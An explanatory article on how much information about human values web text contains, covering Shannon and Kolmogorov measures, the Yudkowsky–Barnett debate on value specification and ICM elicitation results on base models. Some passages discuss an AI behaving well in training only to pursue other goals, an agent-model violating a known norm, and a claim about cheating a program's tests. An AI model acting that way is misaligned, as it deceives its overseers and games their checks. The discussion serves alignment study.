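# How much information about human values web-scale human text contains

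## What would it mean for text to contain information about human values?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text that people wrote. That text includes praise, blame, advice, complaints, laws, sermons and product reviews, so it carries at least some information about what people value. How much it carries matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Some researchers hold that the text already specifies those values, which would leave engineers little to add. If it instead leaves large parts open, the missing parts have to come from somewhere else. However, "values", "information" and "contain" all have several meanings, and much of the disagreement depends on which meanings a writer has in mind.

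### Corpora, base models and post-training

A language model is first trained on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web. Developers crawl a large portion of the web, clean the text, and add selected sources such as code repositories and digitized books, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers. They measure the size of the corpus in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The European consortium OpenEuroLLM released a model on December 2, 2026, and its announcement, *Prelude 9B*, gives the size of the model's corpus as about 10 trillion tokens, of which 80% are English text, mathematics and code and the rest are text in other languages. A person reading day and night would need tens of thousands of years to get through it. The open web corpus RedPajama-v2 is larger, at about 30 trillion tokens, according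 to *UltraX* (2026).

The model learns a single task from the corpus, predicting the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A model with only this training is a base model. Prelude is one, and OpenEuroLLM warns that it cannot hold a conversation, does not refuse requests and has had no safety training. A base model given the opening of a sermon or a racist tirade will write more of the same.

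Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers and reward it for answers that human raters, or other models used in their place, choose. The raters' choices and the company's written rules add new information about values, so a polite and scrupulous assistant is weak evidence about what the web text contained.

### Four things that people call human values

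Alignment researchers often leave "values" undefined. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with values and found that most give no definition and use "preferences" as a stand-in. This lack of clarity also causes problems when collecting material about values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) lists sample comments (an AI should always do the right thing, it should not give advice, it should be fun) and raises the question of whether all of these are values.

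At least four different things go under the name. Suppose a woman moves her elderly father into a care home against his wishes.

People will have a view on whether she did wrong. A verdict like this on an act is a moral judgment, and the web contains enormous numbers of them, often with reasons, because people like to argue about such cases.

How much information a corpus contains about preferences depends on whether one asks about a population or a person. The father's wish to stay in his own house is a personal preference. A corpus may show how common that wish is among people his age, but if he never wrote about it and nobody wrote about him, the corpus contains nothing about him beyond what is true of people like him.

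Some communities share a norm that children should house their parents, and neighbors would think badly of a daughter who did not. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) treats values as desirable goals and norms as rules that govern behavior. A norm can survive even when most people who follow it privately dislike it, so a complete record of a community's norms could still mislead a reader about its members' preferences.

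Finally, there are the ideals people would hold on reflection, after learning more facts, hearing the other side and removing contradictions from their views. *Justice After Identity* (2026), drawing on the philosophers John Rawls and Norman Daniels, describes moral reasoning as mutual adjustment among considered judgments, general principles and background theories. Nobody has finished that process, so no document records its outcome. Text can hold only the materials for it, such as arguments, hard cases and accounts of people changing their minds. Those materials determine an outcome only if people who started from them would reach the same ideals, and they might not.

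The choice among the four determines both how much information is needed and how much the text contains. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences don't capture the content of human values and that an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. On that view, a corpus that described the standards of good assistance well could be enough, even if it revealed little about what any individual wants. *Justice After Identity* sets a more demanding target, because it treats preferences as evidence relevant to alignment and denies that they are its final standard.

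### Measuring information in bits

Information theory offers two ways to measure how much one thing reveals about another, which Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) compare in detail in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*. Both measures use bits. A bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Claude Shannon's theory, from 1948, starts from probabilities. The uncertainty about an unknown Y, its entropy, is

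H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible values of Y. For a balanced yes-or-no question this comes to exactly 1 bit. Mutual information is the number of bits of uncertainty about Y that knowing X removes on average:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. Here X is the corpus and Y is some fact about values. The definition makes sense only if both could have turned out otherwise. Had people approved of different acts, they would have written different sentences, and mutual information measures how reliably a difference in the first would show up in the second.

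Take a list of acts, half of which most people approve of and half of which most people do not. Someone picks an act at random and asks whether people approve. Before any reading, the answer carries 1 bit. Now suppose that a reader of the corpus predicts the answer with 90% accuracy and errs equally often on approved and disapproved acts. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, gives the same structure to a noisy disk drive, which transmits each bit correctly with probability 1 − f and flips it with probability f. The uncertainty left over after hearing such a prediction is

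H(f) = f log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) log₂(1/(1 − f)).

With f = 0.1 this is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152, or about 0.47. The reader has gained 1 − H(0.1), about 0.53 bits. The same formula converts other accuracies:

| Accuracy on a balanced question, symmetric errors | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.71 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 |

The scale is far from linear. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy gains about twice as much information as going from 50% to 75%.

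The conversion from accuracy to bits also depends on the balance of the questions. If people disapprove of nine acts out of ten on the list, a person who has read nothing can answer "disapprove" every time and score 90% without gaining any information. Accuracy can also understate what a reader has learned. If a reader is certain and right about half of a balanced list, is 80% accurate on the rest, and says which half is which, overall accuracy is again 90%, but the information gained averages 0.64 bits per question.

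Bits are also not weighted by importance, so a bit about whether people condone torture counts the same as a bit about whether they mind elbows on the table. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that these basic measures do not distinguish meaningful from meaningless information.

Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, doubted that probabilities suit every case. In a passage quoted by Grünwald and Vitányi, he accepts them for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but finds it unclear how they would apply to the information in a novel. The web is more like the novel, because there is only one web. Kolmogorov's alternative measures the information in an individual object by the length of its shortest description. The conditional description length K(v|c) is the length in bits of the shortest program that, given c as input, outputs v and halts. Let c be the corpus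 and v a full statement of some set of values. If the corpus were irrelevant to the values, K(v|c) would be about as large as K(v), the length of the shortest program that outputs v with no input. If the corpus contained everything needed to state the values, K(v|c) would be only the length of a short program for extracting them.

Suppose v is a list of a million yes-or-no verdicts, evenly split between yes and no, with no pattern that would shorten it. Writing v down takes about a million bits without the corpus. A program that has the corpus can use it to build the 90% accurate reader, run the reader on every act, and then correct its mistakes. This takes about 469,000 bits for the corrections, plus the length of the instructions for building the reader.

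No program can compute K in general, so a working description such as the one above gives only an upper bound on K(v|c), and a much shorter description might exist. Changing the programming language can also shift K by up to a constant number of bits. That shift hardly matters for a description of 469,000 bits, but it could matter a lot for a claim that only a few hundred bits remain.

### Contained, extracted and acted on

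Both measures describe what the text contains without reference to any actual reader. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the measures assume observers with unlimited computing power. A particular model may extract far less from the text.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the gap with intercepted messages in cipher. In Shannon's sense the messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them. To an analyst without the key they are close to worthless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a reader. They fix a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use, and replace each entropy in Shannon's formula with the lowest average error, in bits, that any predictor in V can reach:

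I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. If V contains only methods for reading plain language, the encrypted messages have almost no usable information and the decrypted ones have a lot, so computation has increased the usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with information theory because processing has made existing information easier to use without creating any.

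The distinction matters most for reflective ideals. A theorem follows from its axioms, but proving it may take centuries of work. Similarly, if there is a definite procedure for reflecting on moral questions, and the written record supplies its starting points, then the text could contain the outcome in Kolmogorov's sense even if no existing reader could work it out.

A model can also extract a norm from text without acting on it. For example, a model might predict with 99% accuracy that people disapprove of reading a friend's diary, yet open the diary when working as an agent with the task of finding out a secret. Its predictions would be evidence that it had extracted the norm, even though the norm apparently didn't govern its behavior. This distinction is especially clear in base models, because their training rewards correct predictions of the next token whether the writer was kind or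 vicious. Measuring what a model has extracted also takes care, since a badly worded question can fail to bring out something the model has learned. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out what a model has learned without teaching it the answer.

### What a model's success or failure shows

Nobody can read 10 trillion tokens, so most evidence about the corpus comes from testing models trained on it. Drawing conclusions about the text from these tests relies on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Under this theorem, processing cannot add information, just as a photocopy of a letter cannot reveal more about the sender than the letter does. Formally, for any function T, the output T(X) carries no more information about Y than X does, even if the processing involves randomness.

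In the present case people's values influence what they write, training turns the writing into a model, and the model produces answers to questions. If the only route from the values to the answers runs through the text, then

I(values; answers) ≤ I(values; model) ≤ I(values; text).

A model's success therefore gives a lower bound on how much information the text contains. If a model that learned only from the corpus reaches 90% accuracy on the balanced list of acts, the corpus contains at least 0.53 bits per question about those acts.

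A model's score is evidence of what the text contains only if no other data supplied the answers. Post-training is the most obvious way to violate this condition. Suppose a base model scores 80% and the same model scores 90% after training on human comparisons. The first score implies that the text contains at least 0.28 bits. The scores alone don't show whether the additional 0.25 bits came from the raters or were already in the model and became visible only once it had learned to answer questions properly.

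Pretraining corpora can also violate the proviso. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of about 8.2 trillion tokens that includes synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. If those models had been through post-training, their output may reflect the judgments of human raters, even though the corpus looks like ordinary text. Researchers need access to the data to check. Prelude comes close to allowing this. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reports that the consortium published the data for the main training phase and was still preparing the data for the final one. A test on the version of the model saved before the final phase would at least use a model whose training data others can search.

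Searching the text matters because test questions can end up in it. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) examined ten large corpora in *What's In My Big Data?* and found material from several standard language tests. If a moral test and its answer key are both on the web, a model's high score shows that the text contains those answers, but it gives little evidence of what the text contains about acts that no test-writer thought of.

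The researcher can also add information. In Kolmogorov's version of the inequality, as Grünwald and Vitányi prove it, processing can increase the information by up to the length of the program that does it. For a short, general-purpose training program, this limit is small compared with a million verdicts. The limit is higher if someone has filtered the corpus by moral criteria, or tried hundreds of wordings of a question and kept the one that scored best, because those choices put the researcher's own knowledge of the right answers into the procedure.

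A model's failure on a question about human values does not show that the text lacks the answer. A model may score 50% because it is too small, because its training stopped early, because the question was confusing, or because the answer is scattered through the corpus in a form that no current method can piece together.

Showing that text lacks some piece of information requires a different kind of argument, about how the text was produced. If two populations with different values would have been equally likely to write the same corpus, then reading it doesn't change the odds between those two sets of values, and using a larger model or more computing power won't change them either.

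## Why do some researchers think web text already encodes human values?

The idea that text already specifies human values developed in reply to an older worry that nobody could write those values down for a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives a well-known version of this worry. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

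### The mother in the burning building

Yudkowsky imagines a person in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The device has no mind and does not accept instructions in English, so the user uses a photograph to identify the mother and tells the device to favor futures in which she is farther from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which satisfies the instruction because it moves her far from the building's center.

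A rule against explosions doesn't solve the problem, because the mother might then fall from a second-story window and break her neck. Adding more rules leads to more cases to consider. The user would rather have her back unhurt than badly burned, and led out by a firefighter than by a monster that terrifies her. The user would accept the family dog's death if it saved her, but would prefer that the dog lived too. Yudkowsky compares the growing wish to a giant lookup table with a judgment on every possible course of events. A human rescuer doesn't need the table, because a rescuer who thought of blowing up the building would foresee the mother's death and drop the plan.

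Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." Alignment researchers call the underlying claim the complexity of value, meaning that human values have no short description. Yudkowsky explains in Kolmogorov's terms that some finite message would describe all the judgments a person would make, but that it could still be very long. In the notation introduced earlier, K(v) is large when v is a full statement of a person's values. The examples are good evidence that a handful of rules will fail, but they don't show how long an adequate description would be.

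Popular versions of the argument sometimes made it a claim about what machines could know. Intelligence Explosion's *Value is complex and fragile* says that a mind that did not evolve alongside humans "wouldn't know what not to do", so someone teaching it to bake a cake would have to rule out squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas. This version is much easier to answer, because a machine that had read a million recipes would know not to put squid in a cake.

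### Learning values from books and stories

Several researchers proposed reading as a source of values before language models could do it well. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, favored inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine watches behavior and infers the goal that would explain it. A household robot that sees its owner grind beans and steam milk every morning, then look happy, should conclude that the owner values coffee. In the interview *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (Quanta Magazine, 2015), Russell added that books, films and the web hold an enormous amount of information about what people do and how others regard those actions: "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why."

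The attitudes recorded in text add important information to the record of what people do. A robot that only watched a burglar could infer that the burglar wanted a television, but one that read an account of the trial could also learn that other people disapproved of the theft.

Russell's expectations were fairly modest. He told Quanta Magazine that a machine should be able to get the basics right, though there might be some values that it didn't understand or that people disagreed about. Even the basics matter in a home, where a robot with a gap in its values might cook the family cat because the fridge was empty. In *AI*, an undated set of slides, Russell again cites "vast amounts of evidence" about behavior and attitudes, but he also lists reasons why it is hard to interpret, including that humans are irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed and different from one another. He later said that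 a machine could form a general first estimate of human preferences by reading, then refine it as it got to know a particular person.

Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology made a similar proposal about fiction in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016). Because humanity has no user manual to scan into a computer, he suggested using the collected stories of different cultures instead. Characters act out their culture's values in situations that range from eating at a restaurant to saving the world. A narrator can also report what a character is thinking, which someone watching real people can't observe. But Riedl noted that stories rarely state their values openly, so a computer would probably need human-level comprehension to find them, and that writers leave out what they expect readers to know.

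No program had that level of comprehension in 2016, so Riedl and his colleague Brent Harrison built a much simpler system called Quixote. Georgia Tech's news release *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) explains how it worked. An earlier program, Scheherazade, gathered simple stories about a situation from people online and built a graph of the normal order of events. Quixote converted the graph into rewards and punishments, and an artificial agent then learned from them by trial and error. An agent told only to fetch a prescription as fast as possible would learn to rob the pharmacy, but with rewards drawn from stories, it would learn to wait in line and pay.

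Quixote is weak evidence about what existing literature contains. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) tested the system in a simulated bank robbery, using stories they had commissioned about a situation they chose. The writers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The method also treated the normal course of events as the correct one, which is a risky assumption for most of the web.

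Riedl did not think that learned values would make machines completely safe. According to the National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Challenges in Machine Generation of Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data* (2017), he considered it nearly impossible to guarantee that robots would never harm humans, even by accident. He thought it more reasonable to aim for systems that share human values and act on them.

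### The argument from pretraining

Large language models removed much of the obstacle that Riedl had described. Nobody had to design a program for understanding stories, because models became good at it by predicting the next token of very large amounts of text. The case for learning values from text then became an argument about pretraining, which runs as follows:

1. People constantly write about what they want, what they praise and what they resent.
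2. Predicting this text well requires a model of those attitudes, because the attitudes affect which words come next.
3. A good enough predictor therefore holds a detailed account of human values, and people can consult it by asking questions.
4. So nobody needs to write the values out by hand. Engineers only have to direct a system to the account that the model already holds.

If a man writes on a forum that his brother borrowed his car, dented it and returned it without mentioning the damage, most of the replies will criticize the brother. A model that had not learned how people feel about concealment would give too much probability to replies that congratulate the brother, and training would correct that error.

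This argument is compatible with the complexity of value, because K(v) can be enormous while K(v|c), the description length that remains once the corpus is given, is small. The argument would be much less interesting if values were simple, because programmers could then specify them without the corpus.

A model that predicts text well may not have learned human values in detail. Suppose a forum post and a one-word verdict total 300 tokens, and a model's average uncertainty is 2 bits per token. Of the 600 bits of total uncertainty, the verdict accounts for at most 1 if it answers a balanced yes-or-no question. A model could therefore predict text very well on average and still be mediocre at predicting verdicts. Training does reward the model for getting verdicts right, and the web contains many of them, but only tests of moral knowledge can show how much a given model has learned.

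Web text also contains many accounts of human values, not the single one that the argument's wording implies. A good predictor of that text has to model the attitudes of saints, bullies and everyone in between, so an engineer who wants to use one of these accounts still has to specify which one.

### Barnett's claim about GPT-4

In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett cited GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, as evidence that part of the alignment problem had turned out easier than MIRI's researchers had expected. He claimed that GPT-4 could openly identify good and bad outcomes on request, "with fidelity approaching an average human", at least when the outcomes were described in text.

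Barnett presented this as progress on value identification, the problem of producing a function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones. He distinguished it from getting an AI to understand human values. A system might understand them perfectly but lie about them or stay silent, which would make its understanding useless to anyone who needed a judgment. If engineers had a function whose ratings were available to them, they could in principle build a second system that pursues whatever the function rates highly.

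He considered a solution adequate if it roughly matched human judgment, and he thought GPT-4 was probably on the way to meeting that standard. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he thought the problem of making an AI care about them was unsolved.

Barnett also claimed that MIRI's researchers had expected two separate difficulties, writing down a function that captured human values and getting an AI to pursue it. Part of his evidence was a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI, which used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares explained that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett thought this sounded like a problem of specifying values, and that GPT-4 seemed unlikely to make that sort of mistake.

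GPT-4 had been through post-training, so some of its good judgment may have come from human raters rather than web text. Barnett's argument did not depend on the source, because a model that judges well is equally useful either way.

### Knowing values and acting on them

Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger answered that they had always expected a sufficiently capable AI to know what humans value. They thought the hard part was getting the AI to act on that knowledge. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what a human would approve of. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might belong in the finished machine, but they don't bring anyone closer to building it. He admitted that he and his colleagues had not expected GPT-4, and said their older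 explanations did not guard against being misread on this point for that reason.

On this account, the complexity of value matters because human values have to get into the AI's preferences, which is harder than getting them into its predictions. Bensinger argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs, because an AI that misunderstands human psychology will make mistakes that training can correct, and the defect behind them will probably hurt its work in other subjects too. But an AI that understands people and doesn't care about them can be just as good at astrophysics as one that does care.

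Another participant objected that developers control the training signal and can punish bad preferences in as many examples as they like. Bensinger replied that this would not always separate good preferences from bad ones. An AI that wanted something else entirely would still behave well in training, and earn the same rewards, if it believed this would help it get what it wanted.

Barnett replied that his claim was about an explicit function that people could consult, and that he had never accused MIRI of saying an AI would fail to understand human values. Bensinger accepted the clarification but said that MIRI had never considered such a function an important part of the problem. Barnett then cited a passage from Arbital, a wiki on alignment, that he took to be Yudkowsky's. The passage describes a function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return its true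 value, and it suggests that having this function would probably solve the whole problem.

The same passage comes close to the argument from pretraining. It says a rule for working out human values from all the available evidence could plausibly be much simpler than the values themselves, although it adds that every formal proposal for such a rule had quickly failed as of 2017. In the terms used here, such a rule would make K(v|c) much smaller than K(v), where c is all the available evidence and not only text.

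Barnett agreed that his view amounted to saying that GPT had made the required instruction very short, since a program could call the model and ask what was good. A critic replied that a program could also dial a random phone number and put the same question to whoever answered. That instruction is just as short, yet nobody thinks it solves alignment. The comparison is a good argument against the idea that a short instruction is enough for safety, but it doesn't show that the instruction is longer than Barnett thought. Others pointed out that a stranger on the phone would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas an AI system could have a language model built in and consult it at every step.

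### Where the dispute concerns the text

Most of this exchange is about what MIRI's researchers believed in 2008 or 2017 and whether an AI will act on what it knows, not about what text contains. The second question depends on how people train the AI, and Bensinger's objection would hold even if the web stated every human judgment explicitly.

Both sides expected a capable AI to predict ordinary moral judgments, so they were closer on this point than the tone of the debate suggests. Their agreement does not establish that text is enough, because Soares described the AI as reading Wikipedia and also watching some humans, and Yudkowsky was talking about a superintelligence, which could extract far more from the same evidence than any existing model.

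They disagreed more clearly about whether text covers the values that a very powerful AI would need. One participant replied to Barnett's side that the useful target was something like corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction from human operators, and that the training data lacked it because humans don't have that value. Another answered that people write about such things all the time, for instance when they discuss continuing to do what someone has asked. The second position seems stronger as a claim about what the text contains. A text can describe a disposition that its author lacks, and alignment researchers have discussed corrigibility on the open web for years. It is much less clear whether those descriptions are precise enough to guide a powerful system.

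Soares offered a related test. He predicted that the next generation of models, if trained only on data from before 1990, would not come up with certain indirect proposals for what a superintelligent machine should do. One was Yudkowsky's idea that it should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. If a model did come up with such an idea, that would show that older text holds enough material to reach it without copying alignment researchers, but a model's failure would not show that the material was missing. Soares also said that the test was only loosely related to the ability he had in mind.

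Barnett and Soares still disagreed about how good the judgments have to be. Barnett thought ordinary human judgment was a fair standard, because *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is about the judgments that "you would make". Soares doubted that ordinary people could directly name what is worth optimizing for, at least in a form safe to give a superintelligence, though he thought sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly. If Barnett is right, the text needs to record the moral judgments that people actually make, but if Soares is right, it may have to meet the much harder standard of supporting conclusions that nobody has yet written down.

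### The argument since 2023

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his 2007 essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as a claim about what AI could not understand. He wrote that the essay was about the complexity of what one would have to get a superintelligence to want.

The other reading survives in *Alignment is proven tractable*, an undated essay on the forum LessWrong. It says that nearly all discussion of AI risk from before about 2022 assumed that nobody could convey their values to a computer, and that language models have overturned this assumption. The essay calls alignment tractable but does not call it solved. Its history is too sweeping, since Russell was already recommending books and films as a source of values in 2015. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* is more careful. It says that models trained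 to imitate human text don't behave as the classical arguments suggest, but it does not conclude that they are safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online answers to readers' questions. One answer, *If AIs are trained on human data...*, addresses whether such training makes a model more likely to care about the things that humans have concepts for. It begins, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They accept that models have learned facts about words such as "love" and "kindness" because those facts help with prediction, and that human concepts may become involved in whatever drives a model. They compare hoping for the right drives to hoping that monkeys at typewriters will produce the first act of *Hamlet*. They say that allowing some spelling mistakes would make success astronomically more likely, but the attempt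 would still be hopeless.

A second answer, *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, describes an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar without becoming drunk herself, which would make her worse at the task. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a model trained only on the kindest things people have written might similarly express beautiful sentiments, but "It wouldn't be real."

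The actress analogy shows why a model's kind words aren't good evidence that it is kind, but it is a poor reason to conclude that the model has no preferences of its own. A participant in the 2023 exchange had already asked what evidence about a model's inner workings would justify saying that it merely predicts what people want. The analogy also doesn't count against the view that text contains detailed information about values, because an actress who can predict each drunk in the bar must know a great deal about them.

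Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, are more hopeful about how such models would behave. They examine six arguments that an advanced algorithm trained to imitate humans would threaten human survival, including two by Yudkowsky, and explain why they think each fails. Their case would apply most directly to base models, because post-training rewards an assistant for more than imitation. It also doesn't require the text to contain a full account of human values, since a system that imitates people closely could be about as safe as they are without anyone extracting a description of their values.

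## How much moral judgment can be recovered from a model trained only on text?

GPT-4's verdicts could not settle how much moral information the web contains, because human raters had also shaped that model. Base models, which are trained only on text, give more direct evidence, but their answers to direct moral questions are often little better than guesses. Researchers therefore need a way to elicit these models' verdicts and a large set of cases that people have already judged to compare them with.

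### Two collections of moral verdicts

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples. In the commonsense part, a narrator describes doing something, such as feeding expired meat to a neighbor's dog, and the model must judge whether it was clearly wrong. In the utilitarian part, the model must pick which of two scenarios would be more pleasant for the person in it, such as eating a sour apple rather than a pod of laundry detergent. The other parts cover justice (whether a claim to deserve something is reasonable), deontology (whether an excuse for refusing a request is reasonable) and virtue (which character trait someone has shown).

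English-speaking Amazon Mechanical Turk workers from the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the scenarios. Other workers then relabeled each scenario, and Hendrycks and colleagues threw out scenarios with low agreement. The longer commonsense cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The benchmark includes only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

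*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used four parts of ETHICS, leaving out virtue, and the larger Commonsense Norm Bank, which holds about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments on claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." The Norm Bank's makers built it by merging several older datasets, including the commonsense part of ETHICS, so high scores on the two benchmarks are not independent.

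### How a model can label questions without human answers

Alizadeh and colleagues elicited the verdicts with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). ICM starts with a list of unlabeled claims, each followed by "I think this Claim is", and searches for a good set of True and False labels for the whole list.

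A good set has high mutual predictability. This means that if one hides any single label and shows the base model all the other claims with their labels, the model gives the hidden label a high probability. For a set of labels D, with claims x and labels y, mutual predictability is

P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled claims).

Calling every claim True would make the labels easy to predict, so the method also counts contradictions, I(D). It would be a contradiction, for example, to accept both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The overall score is

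U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D),

where α sets the weight of predictability against consistency. The search for a high score runs as follows:

1. Label a few claims at random, usually eight.
2. Pick another claim, or return to an old one, and give it the label that the base model finds most probable after reading the current labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
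4. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. If it lowers the score by an amount Δ, keep it only with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the number T shrinks as the search proceeds. Early on, the search can therefore escape from a bad start, and later it rarely accepts a step backward.
5. Repeat until every claim has a label, which takes about two to four visits per claim.

The random labels in the first step carry no information about the right answers. When Wen and colleagues started with labels that were all wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately, because later steps corrected the labels.

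They give a small example with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on the tests for a computer program is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Exactly one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four ways to label them. Two of these favor honest behavior in one pair and dishonest behavior in the other, so neither pair helps to predict the other. The remaining two follow a single pattern, but one of them favors dishonest behavior in both pairs. That labeling scores lower because the model has learned how people use the word "harmless" and gives "honesty is more harmless than lying" a higher probability of being true. The model therefore reaches the human answer through its knowledge of a word that a person put into the claim.

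*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of why such methods can work. The most coherent behavior is the one with the shortest description for someone who already has the pretrained model. This is close to the conditional description length K(v|c) from earlier, with the model in place of the corpus. Verdicts that follow a common concept have a shorter description than an arbitrary list of verdicts. The verdicts with the shortest description may not be the ones people would endorse, so the method needs testing against human answers.

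### Results on four base models

Alizadeh and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers set by training. They drew 2,024 claims at random from Norm Bank and 1,024 examples from each of the four parts of ETHICS. ICM reached at least 81% on Norm Bank with every model. The table compares some of ICM's results with the same base models' scores on a plain question, and converts both into bits.

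| Task and base model | Plain question | Bits | ICM | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, Mistral-7B | 67% | 0.09 | 96% | 0.76 |
| Commonsense, Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 0.07 | 86% | 0.42 |
| Deontology and justice, Llama-3.1-8B | about 58% | 0.02 | about 80% | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian, Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 0.20 | 82% | 0.32 |
| Utilitarian, Mistral-7B | 49% | 0.00 | 60% | 0.03 |
| Utilitarian, Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 0.00 | 60% | 0.03 |

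The 81% accuracy on Norm Bank comes to about 0.30 bits per question. All these figures use the earlier formula, 1 − H(f), and assume that half of the right answers are True. Under that assumption they are minimums, because a model's answers carry at least as much information when its errors lean in one direction. If the split were 70/30, an accuracy of 81% would guarantee only about 0.18 bits. A rough balance is plausible because workers wrote clearly wrong acts and acceptable ones side by side when building the benchmarks.

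Sampling error also affects the low scores. With 1,024 examples, a measured accuracy of 60% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 57% to 63%, or 0.01 to 0.05 bits per question. Multiplying the bits per question by the number of questions doesn't give the total information, because many of the claims are similar and the answer to one can be partly predicted from the answers to others.

On Norm Bank, the Llama chat models, which were trained with human ratings, scored about 8 percentage points higher than their base models on plain questions. ICM raised the base models' scores above the chat models' without human raters. So for questions like these, the base models already held enough information to account for the chat models' advantage.

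Human labels did not add much either. On Norm Bank, three of the four models did slightly better after further training on labels from ICM than chat models did after training on human labels. Alizadeh and colleagues also used ICM to label 4,000 claims, then trained a reward model, which scores answers, to label the rest of a large training set. The reward model's accuracy on claims outside that set was between 71.3% and 75.4%, close to that of a reward model trained with human labels. This amounts to 0.14 to 0.20 bits per question, noticeably less than the direct results.

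### The weak scores on pleasantness

Llama-3.1-70B scored 82% on a utilitarian task where Llama-3.1-8B scored 60%. If the larger model learned the answers from its corpus, then the corpus contained the information, and the smaller model or the method failed to extract it.

Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the task is hard because it involves weighing consequences across people. That seems doubtful, because Hendrycks and colleagues had workers rank each scenario only by how pleasant it was for the person in it. The prompt's wording may have made the task harder. In Alizadeh and colleagues' sample prompt, the opening question is which statement is more "useful", but the claim to judge is that one is more "pleasant". Some pairs also contain scenarios that are about equally pleasant. In both scenarios of one pair, the narrator plays hide and seek with a younger brother. He giggles every time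 in the first, and in the second the game tires him out enough to nap without whining.

In an older experiment, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler system, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which turns a text into a list of 1,536 numbers. They fed in the utilitarian scenarios and found the first principal component, the direction along which these lists vary most. Position along this direction correctly identified the more pleasant scenario 73.9% of the time, which is about 0.17 bits per question. BERT-large, an older language model that other researchers had trained on the human answers, scored 74.6%. Using 300 directions raised the best accuracy to 81.84%.

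Freire and colleagues used the human answers to learn which end of the direction was pleasant and where to put a threshold. They also point out that the choice of dataset was a form of supervision. Its makers wrote pairs of scenarios that differ mainly in how pleasant they are, so it is less surprising that the largest variation tracks pleasantness. The 73.9% result also stood out among those from several models and five prompt wordings, so it probably overstates somewhat how well the method works.

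### Moral concepts inside the models

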